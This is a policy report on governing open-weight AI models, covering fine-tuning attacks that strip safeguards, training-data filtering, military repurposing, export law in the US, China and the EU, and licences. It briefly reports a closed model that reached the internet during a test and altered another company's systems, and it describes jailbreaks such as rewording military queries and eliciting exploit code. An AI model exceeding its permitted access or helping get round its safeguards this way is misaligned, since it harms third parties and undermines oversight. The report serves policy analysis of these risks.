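Casper and colleagues report that the best methods withstand at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning when someone other than the inventors tests them. Inventors often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Some of that difference comes from the units, because each step adjusts the weights using a batch of examples, so several hundred steps can easily use several thousand examples. The claims of tens of thousands are harder to reconcile with the outside tests. Inventors tend to train their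 models against a narrow set of attacks, and a safeguard that resists those can fail against others. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Harmless fine-tuning can undo these safeguards too. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, its protection soon stopped working.

Several hundred training steps is a low barrier. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Someone who has set up the hardware and software to run a hundred steps can leave the machine running for longer. These methods may discourage beginners, but only until someone publishes an altered copy.

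### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data works better against tampering, at least in small models. If a model never learned a subject, fine-tuning has to teach it from the beginning.

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats and searched the training data for these terms. The strictest filter removed every document that contained enough of the terms to be flagged, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless, which roughly halved the share removed at that stage. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as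 training.

To measure the result, the team used multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but not itself dangerous. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46 per cent, when random guessing among four options would give 25. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model is never shown the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

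The team then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

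Even at 10,000 steps, the attack costs little to run. It took about 17 hours on two server chips, or perhaps a hundred dollars at ordinary rental prices. The data is likely to cost more. The questions and documents the team used had cost their original makers more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think a good set of dangerous material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Nobody has measured how well a cheaper set would work. An attacker who already has the experts and the papers might have little use for the model.

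A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant scientific abstract well when the team gave it to them. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but none of the combined defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. This is a fair point about experts, but a novice might need a model's explanation more than the paper itself. Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether large models not trained on a subject use retrieved material about it as well as models that were.

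It is also unclear whether the result will hold for leading models. The filtered models were small, had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other models of their size. Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 80 times as many as the filtered models, so a filter would have to catch far more material, some of it in other languages or in pictures. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists as an unsolved problem whether a filter can find enough of the dangerous text at that scale without discarding much harmless science. A sufficiently capable model might also deduce some of the missing facts.

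OpenAI reduced several biological data sets by about half for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This is weaker evidence against filtering than it seems, because a model may be able to learn a subject quite well from half the material. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, removed nearly everything its filter could identify. Casper and colleagues cautiously conclude that the details of the filter matter, and complain that developers rarely publish them.

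Filtering training data seems to keep harmful knowledge out of a model but not to prevent harmful behaviour. When other researchers removed offensive and generally harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the results differ because some harmful acts need more exact information than others. A model can produce abuse without any particular fact, but it cannot explain a laboratory technique that was missing from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data to weaken the model's knowledge further, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

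### Why these measures do little about military use

These methods suit the risk of biological weapons because the dangerous knowledge is specialised. It appears in a small share of documents, most users never ask about it, and experts can write a test for it. The methods suit military uses less well, because the abilities that armies get from released models are mostly the ones customers want.

Worst-case testing requires a developer to decide which harms to look for. OpenAI's policy covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, but not intelligence analysis, supply planning or the choice of targets. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss did not test for military skill, though the smaller gpt-oss model became the basis of the military model EdgeRunner 20B. There is also no agreed score at which a model becomes too good at military staff work.

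Tamper resistance helps only when the developer has suppressed a capability or behavior, and most military uses don't trigger any safeguard. A developer could train the model to refuse openly military questions and try to make those refusals hard to remove, but users could get around many of them by rewording the question, for example by describing a convoy as a delivery fleet.

Filtering the training data has the same difficulty. No small set of documents teaches a model to plan, translate or recognise a lorry, and removing those abilities would ruin the product. A developer could remove military manuals and histories, but armies write their own and can fine-tune a model on them or supply the relevant pages with each question. They hardly face the scarcity of data that makes a biological filter hard to undo. Filtering might still worsen the shortage of military text that Chinese institutes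 already face, but the gaps in Llama's military knowledge did not stop them from converting it.

Hacking falls in between. It needs specialised skill, and the harm is easy to describe, but a programmer looking for a flaw to repair does much the same work as an attacker looking for one to exploit. Bengio and colleagues give coding as an example of the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Removing the skill from a model would remove much of what people pay for. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence at all.

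### Whether to withhold a model

A developer that cannot make a model safe can keep the weights private. The usual argument against doing so is that only the added risk counts, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing models and tools allow. Wallace and colleagues, Thinking Machines and the makers of Beam all relied partly on this argument. It is a sensible way to judge one release, because withholding a model prevents very little if a criminal can already download three equally capable ones.

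Judging each release only by the risk it adds to existing models sets no limit on total risk. If each new model may be up to 5 per cent more dangerous than the best one available, the best model could be 63 per cent more dangerous after ten releases that all follow the rule. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the total risk. This approach also lets the least careful developer set the standard, because once one company has published a dangerous model, every other company can cite it to justify its own release.

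Estimates of absolute risk involve a lot of guesswork. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a forum essay, considers models able to help cause a pandemic and values each life at $1 million to $10 million. It estimates that publishing the weights would have to raise GDP by about 0.1 to 1 per cent, compared with offering the same model without open weights, to make up for the expected deaths. The essay expresses doubt that the benefits are that large. If the percentages refer to world output, roughly $100 trillion a year, both ends of the range imply about 100,000 expected deaths a year. Nobody can measure this number, and a tenfold error would change the conclusion. The essay also includes a benefit that is hard to quantify, which is that researchers outside the AI companies can study and alter open models, and this may reduce the chance of losing control of later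 ones.

Withholding a model also hurts defenders. Tse and colleagues point out that security teams can run an open-weight model on their own machines to search for flaws or respond to an attack, without depending on a few suppliers. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to respond to a breach in July 2026. According to Thinking Machines, the team that won a US government contest in automated cyber defence had fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws. Researchers have also learned much of what they know about the weakness of safeguards from experiments on open weights.

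These benefits do not always require publishing the weights immediately. Thinking Machines proposes first giving defenders early access through its own servers, then opening monitored access to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Customers can also fine-tune a model on the company's machines, where the company can watch for misuse and cut off anyone responsible. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so the proposal suits its business, but early access gives defenders time to prepare.

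Zhipu also released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access, and finally it published the full weights. The attacker who broke into South Korean financial firms that autumn used the model in some sessions, so the staged release evidently did not keep it from criminals for long.

According to the displacement argument, users who cannot get one model will go to a less careful supplier. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, predicts that restrictions without a supervised alternative will push people towards unofficial channels, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation. His evidence is mostly indirect, including chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that their employees used forbidden AI tools. Both show that people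 evade restrictions, but neither concerns a model whose developer withheld the weights. Gomes expects less displacement if users can legitimately use a comparable service.

The market provides stronger evidence in the case of American developers. The strongest open-weight model in general ability is Chinese, so an army or a criminal group could still download it even if every American company stopped publishing weights. The argument is much weaker for a model that is better than every open alternative, because users would have no equivalent. It also assumes that other suppliers will keep publishing weights.

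### The exemption from the American review

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for the most capable new models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported on 5 August that open-weight models from American companies were exempt. The White House had no plans to publish the review's framework, so it is hard to say exactly what the exempt models avoid.

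MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, believes that the exemption also covers Chinese models. He attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association. The campaign aimed to stop export controls and other restrictions that some officials had suggested for Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to excuse them from testing.

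He gives Meta as an example. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. That business decision would exempt the newer model from review, even though publishing the weights makes any fault in it harder to correct.

Reviewers can assess an open model without testing its safeguards. They can fine-tune the model for harm first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge how dangerous the result is. This answers a common defence of the exemption, that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, because the owner of a closed model can notice the abuse and close the account.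 Such a review would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one, since a closed model's owner can still act on a danger it discovers later.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail the review, and to require the review for any model sold in the United States, including Chinese ones. He thinks this would give Washington leverage in safety talks with Beijing. It might keep a dangerous Chinese model out of many American companies, but a Chinese military unit could still download it in China.

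## Export law applied to model weights

The American safety review exempts open-weight models, but the US government can also use export law, which is older and carries criminal penalties. In June 2026 it used that law to make Anthropic withdraw two closed models within hours. Export law is much harder to apply to open-weight models, because most export rules exempt anything the public can already obtain.

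### When a model counts as a controlled item

The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists mostly describe equipment, then add the related software and technology. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and arms control, explains that a trained model could count as either software or technology, each of which has its own test.

Software needs a licence if a control list describes it by its technical parameters, or if it is "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item. Officials therefore ask whether the software gives the item a particular function or brings it up to the listed performance. A model that steers a listed missile meets this test, but a chatbot that missile engineers use to write emails does not. Some governments apply the test more strictly than others, so the same model may need a licence in one country and not in another.

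Wassenaar defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". Blueprints and manuals are the usual examples, but SIPRI thinks training data and finished models could also qualify. Technology needs a licence only if it is "required" to reach the performance that put the item on the control list, so information that is merely useful to the engineers does not need one.

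Neither test measures how capable a model is. Even the most powerful general-purpose model may fail both, because its developer did not make it for any listed item. Basic learning algorithms usually fail for the same reason. Training data gives officials more evidence, since someone has to choose and label it with a product in mind. Ten thousand thermal images of tanks, sorted by type, are a fairly clear sign of the intended product. Arms makers often commission such data sets, which makes their models easier to classify.

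Software and information "in the public domain" are generally exempt from export controls, as are basic research and software on general sale. Under Wassenaar's definition, an item is in the public domain if anyone may pass it on without restriction, and copyright terms do not change that. A licence that forbids military use therefore probably does not disqualify open weights from the exemption.

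Export law also has a catch-all for unlisted items. Wassenaar's version applies to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them, and to military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Russia and China can veto any embargo on themselves, so the military-use provision will never cover the countries whose armies worry Western governments most. Individual governments can go further, and the United States applies its own military end-use rules to both countries.

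### From a public vision model to a drone

Suppose a university group publishes a vision model that finds cars and people in photographs. The model is in the public domain, so no export rule applies. The authorities can see the release and download the file, but they cannot see who else has it. The host's records would show accounts and internet addresses, but not why anyone downloaded the model.

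A firm then fine-tunes the model on labelled images of military vehicles. Export law still mostly doesn't apply, because nothing has left the country. (Under American law, however, giving controlled technology to foreign employees at home can count as an export.) But the legal position has changed, because the new weights are private, so the exemption no longer covers them, and the training images show a military purpose.

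Whether the derivative needs a licence depends on how the firm built it. If the firm adapted it to feed a target's position to the guidance system of a particular military drone, it has fairly clearly modified the software for a controlled item. If the firm built a general detector of armoured vehicles that works on any video, a lawyer could argue that the software belongs to no listed item, and that researchers use the same kind of tool to count tanks in news footage. The authorities see none of this work, which may take an afternoon on an office computer.

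When the firm sends the weights to a buyer abroad, it has to decide whether it needs an export licence. A controlled model needs one, and an uncontrolled model needs one only if the catch-all applies. Customs officers do not inspect the transfer, because the file travels over an encrypted connection. SIPRI notes that authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics, which means searching a company's records afterwards, and that some exporters do not realise they are exporting. Authorities therefore learn of the transfer only if the firm applies for a licence or they already have a reason to investigate.

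The firm could also post the derivative publicly and tell the buyer where to find it. A prosecutor might argue that this was really an export to the buyer. A business would rarely want to give its product away, but a volunteer who supports the buyer's side in a war might not mind.

Finally, the buyer installs the model in a drone. The United States also claims authority over items that change hands abroad, but officials first have to learn of the transfer. Their best evidence would probably be a wrecked drone, but the computer board in Russia's V2U drone did not show where its software came from.

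A buyer can avoid the one step that export law clearly covers by doing the fine-tuning itself. It then needs only the published model, which is exempt. ChatBIT's makers did this. Export law can therefore restrict a firm that sells converted models, which may matter to a small state or an armed group without its own engineers, but it does very little to restrict an army that has them.

SIPRI suggests clearer guidance on the two tests, wider military end-use controls, and new list entries for sensitive uses such as facial recognition. These would help with the sale abroad but would not affect the original publication. New entries are also hard to agree on because the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia but not China, works by consensus.

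An earlier attempt to list software by what it does went badly. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy in Focus, reports that Wassenaar added "intrusion software" to its control list in 2013, in terms so vague that they covered ordinary security testing. After researchers and companies objected, the US Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule and did not issue a narrower one until 2021. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, considers this typical and judges that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

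### The American rule on closed weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration introduced an export test based on size instead of purpose. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion dealt mostly with chips, but it also required licences to export the weights of certain closed models. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* identifies the new control list entry as 4E091. The letter E stands for technology, so the government treated weights as information rather than software.

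The entry applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications. A common estimate of the operations in a training run is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of tokens. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

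Open-weight models of any size were exempt. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, closed models above the threshold were also exempt if they were less powerful than the best open ones. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could export controlled weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

The exemption for weaker closed models makes sense, because there is little point in stopping a company from selling abroad what foreigners can download for free. But it tied the control to the progress of open models. If officials had counted Chinese releases and judged power by test scores, Raschka's measure of the gap between open and closed models suggests that a leading closed model might have fallen outside the control about three months after it appeared. The rule would have restricted the sale or transfer of a handful of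 unpublished models, and was never meant to stop anyone from repurposing a published one.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, although people have often described it as dead since the announcement. GAO reasoned that the department had not completed the formal steps to repeal the rule. It also found that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

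The repeal took another six months. The department had sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrawn it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It rescinded the framework in November through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about renting out chips. That rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, states that it never enforced the framework, so the control on weights was law for 22 months without any test of whether it could work.

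### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and repairing software flaws.

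On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny access to both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

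The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

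The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read and repair code, and that it turned up minor, known flaws. The company later tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight series.

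Anthropic stood to gain from that result, but it named the models, so the government could easily repeat the test. If the result is right, foreigners could have got the help described in the Amazon report from a Chinese model, so the order did not keep it from them. The government may still have feared that one gap in the safeguards meant there were others. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but it expected that someone eventually would.

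At first, the government treated similar models differently. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* points out that the order left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 available, although AISI had found that it could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the administration had also restricted GPT-5.6 by 1 July.

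On 13 June, the day after the order, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It advertised the model as one that customers could run anywhere, on their own machines. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that this was no coincidence. The advertising may well have been a response to the order, but training a model takes much longer than a day, so Zhipu must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready. The release shows that foreign customers had an alternative, but not how many switched to it.

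Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models received under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and that in 2026 they accounted for about 61 per cent of usage among the top models. Most of that rise must have happened before June, and low prices are a likelier cause than an order that lasted less than three weeks. Their argument about trust is more convincing, because a foreign bank that builds its software on an American model now knows that Washington can abruptly switch the model off.

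On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that this came 18 days after the shutdown. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

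The order had an effect because one company controlled every copy of the model and could withdraw it, change the safeguards and put it back. The same order sent to the developer of a published open-weight model could stop only the developer's own service and perhaps its next release.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The legal basis of the order was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence, without the usual public rulemaking. It cited a section on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but it covered every foreign national and named no military-intelligence use. It also cited a provision that allows interim controls on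 emerging technology.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department could have been trying to control: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. The rule does not cover citizens or permanent residents, so it would not affect all of those people, but it could lock out some of the engineers needed to repair the fault.

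A model's answers might also count as technology, which American export rules define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Working attack code could qualify. But such a rule would cover only particular answers, while the letter named the models themselves.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that using a model remotely does not involve a "release" of it, because a user who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department's rules support this view. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and in 2016 it said that merely potential access to technology does not count as release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already applied.

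The department's best answer is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the responses. Chinese military researchers have done this with closed American models. The Harvard Law Review essay replies by comparing distillation to recovering the source code of ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is reasonable but not decisive, because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

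The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exception for published software. That conflicts with its main argument, because if customers never received the model, Anthropic neither exported it to them nor published it. The exception fits an open-weight model much better. Once anyone can download the weights, American export rules no longer apply to them, so an "is informed" letter would have no effect.

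A lawsuit filed on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the order, challenged it on some of these grounds. The January 2025 list entry for weights was still law at the time, although the essay treats it as gone. The entry would not have helped much, because it covered exports of the weights, and Anthropic's customers only had access to the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

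### China's Announcement No. 48

China is now the main source of leading open-weight models, so its export law matters at least as much as America's. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries issued *Announcement No. 48* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), which contains a rule already in force and a proposal to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of the technologies concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The others concern medicine and solar power.

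Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, reports in *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies* (2026) that the draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters. It would also restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws and ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and may not export banned ones.

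| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for models above 2 trillion parameters | Proposed |
| Ban on exporting AI for generating malicious code | Proposed |
| Automatic licences for later open releases | Proposed, as reported by Caixin |
| Registration before exporting any technology in the draft | In force since 16 October |

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The proposals are not yet in force. Until the ministries adopt a revised catalogue and put it into effect, exporters only have to register.

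Registration applies when a Chinese owner sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Exporters must also register deals already in progress. They must name the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The announcement lists no grounds for refusing a registration, so for now registration mainly gives the government information.

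The draft does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so models that Chinese companies have already published are exempt, as in the American rule. But if later releases get automatic licences, as Caixin reports, publishing a large model would count as an export that needs permission, which the government would grant without a review.

An automatic licence gives the government notice of each release and a procedure it could later tighten, though it stops nothing by itself. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had argued in August that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights but had not decided how to balance openness against security. Xi Jinping had called for both in a July speech. Webster thought hacking was a more likely reason for a crackdown than political dissent, because the state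 already watches its own internet closely. The draft's two entries on hacking fit that expectation.

Those entries could matter more than the size threshold, depending on how officials read them. If officials count searches for flaws by a general-purpose model, such as Zhipu's latest, as "AI-assisted", the entry would cover many models well below 2 trillion parameters. If they count only searches by dedicated tools, the entry would not cover general-purpose models.

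China's threshold is easier to check than America's was. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but the number of training operations appears only in the developer's records. But a parameter count is a poorer guide to a model's ability than the number of training operations. A developer can stay just under 2 trillion parameters and train the model for longer, and companies regularly make smaller models that match last year's large ones. Inkling, with about a trillion parameters, would be well below the threshold if a Chinese company had made it.

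None of this limits the Chinese military, which gets its DeepSeek models domestically. The announcement could eventually restrict what foreign armies and criminals get from China.

### The European Union's rules for people who modify models

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on what happens when someone modifies another company's model, though it is not an export law. It excludes AI systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. It reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

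The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must follow the Act, as must anyone who later puts a military system to civilian use. But if the firm in the drone example sold its derivative of the vision model only to armed forces, the derivative would fall outside the Act. The Act would not require the firm to tell any authority about the derivative or its sale.

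For civilian uses, the EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was trained. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and their duties then cover only the modification.

Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to the threshold. If each of ChatBIT's 100,000 records held 500 tokens and the team went through them three times, the fine-tuning used 150 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of the trillion used in the original training. The threshold is more than two thousand times higher. Removing a model's safeguards can take even less computing power. A threshold based on computing power therefore covers companies that substantially retrain a model, but not those that change its purpose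 with little computing power.

The Act also has a rule based on purpose. Someone who changes the intended use of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by turning a general tool into one that screens job applicants, takes on the duties of its provider. This is a better pattern for a rule on repurposing because it applies to the person who made the change, regardless of how much computing the change required. But the military cases fall under the exclusion, and criminals will not comply with the rule.

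Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the EU gained the power to enforce its rules on the largest general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it uses that power.

### Free speech and licences to publish

A government that wanted export law to cover open weights would have to require a licence to publish them. In the United States, this raises a problem under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak.

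The objection comes largely from a dispute over encryption in the 1990s. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann, whose email encryption program had spread abroad. Another programmer, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but in 2000 a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

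Programmers write source code and read each other's, so it carries ideas between people, whereas a training program sets a model's weights and nobody can read them. Supporters of the free-speech objection can answer that a music file is also unreadable without a machine, that developers make expressive choices about their models' output, and that researchers share weights to study them.

Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted the program's function. The same reasoning could support a licence requirement for a model that helps people make pathogens, since the danger comes from running the model. A requirement based on the political content of a model's output would be harder to defend.

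Vagle (2026) replies to the objection in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, arguing that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short fixed time, go to court to make a ban last, and prove that the ban is justified. A licensing office for weights could work under similar rules, with published criteria and a deadline after which the developer may publish.

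In June, the government imposed a licence requirement without giving a public standard, many details or a deadline for its decision. The order concerned access to a closed model, not publication, but a developer who received the same letter just before an open release would have had just as few stated grounds to contest. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if the government intends to control whether models are available. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a clear and fair law.

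Better procedure would answer much of the constitutional objection, but an American licensing office could still delay an American developer while a Chinese developer published a similar model. The compromise that ended the encryption dispute took the law's limited reach into account. Since 2000 the United States has generally let people publish encryption source code as long as they tell the government where to find it. The automatic licences reported in China's draft are similar, in that the government learns about the release but does not choose who may use it.

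## Licences, repositories and hosting companies

Where the law lets developers publish a model, private companies decide much of what happens to it next. The developer attaches a licence, a website stores the file, and many users run it on another company's machines. Any of these companies can set conditions or refuse service without waiting for a new law. They have less power over armies and criminals, who usually don't need to stay on good terms with them.

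### What a use policy forbids

A licence gives people permission to copy and alter a model, and a use policy lists what they may not do with it. Meta's policy for Llama forbids military work, espionage, nuclear applications and ordinary crimes such as fraud. Some developers write the policy into the licence, so a user who breaks it loses the right to use the model. Others only publish it on a website.

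A use policy is a private arrangement, so normally only the developer can enforce it, not the police or the victim of an attack. To do so, the developer needs a legal claim against the particular user. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why the developer may not have one.

A contract claim requires the user to have agreed to the terms. American courts are generally sceptical of terms that sit behind a link and that nobody had to accept. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from its official pages, but someone who gets a derivative from a third party's page may never see them. A copyright claim doesn't require agreement, but the developer may not own a copyright in the weights, because copyright protects the work of human authors and a training program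 sets the weights. No court has settled the question. Even a developer with a good claim will rarely learn of a breach.

### Meta's change of policy

When Reuters reported on ChatBIT in November 2024, Meta answered that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. Meta could do little more, because a lawsuit would have needed a court with jurisdiction over the Chinese institutes involved and someone in China willing to enforce the judgment. Its claim may also have been weaker than its statement implied. ChatBIT's base model was probably the first Llama, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers and which leaked online within about a week. If ChatBIT's makers used a leaked copy, they had probably never agreed to Meta's terms.

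Days later, Meta exempted American national-security agencies and their contractors, such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, from its ban on military use. The exemption mattered to the contractors because they make promises to the government about their software and could lose business if they breached a licence. It made no difference to the Chinese institutes, which had used Llama without permission and could go on doing so. The original ban had therefore probably done more to keep Llama out of the American armed forces than out of the Chinese ones. Nobody has counted the contractors who held back, but Meta would have had little reason to announce an exemption if they had all been ignoring the ban.

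The episode also shows why a use policy shouldn't be treated as a lasting commitment. Meta invoked its ban against China and within days lifted it for the armed forces it preferred, without needing anyone's consent.

### What most licences allow

Most of the popular open-weight models come with no use policy that a downloader would see. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, where the developer describes the model, but only 106 of the 500 (21.2 per cent) had a card that referred to a use policy. Permissive open-source licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT, covered 61.4 per cent of the models and allow almost any use. Another 15 per cent had no explicit licence.

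A permissive licence can override a developer's use policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights with no conditions on purpose, so a separate list of forbidden uses contradicts it, and a court may well follow the licence. The Open Source Initiative doesn't approve licences that discriminate against a field of work, so any licence it approves also permits military use.

Alibaba's Qwen models, almost a fifth of the sample, have this conflict. Alibaba has published a usage policy, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, and most of the models carry Apache 2.0. DeepSeek's terms vary by model. The licence it wrote for its early models restricts military use, among other things, but it released R1 under the MIT licence, without those restrictions. Its smaller models built on other companies' weights also carry the original developer's terms. If the Chinese military laboratory that asked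 for "DeepSeek-70B" meant the version built on Llama, its planned use would have broken Meta's policy.

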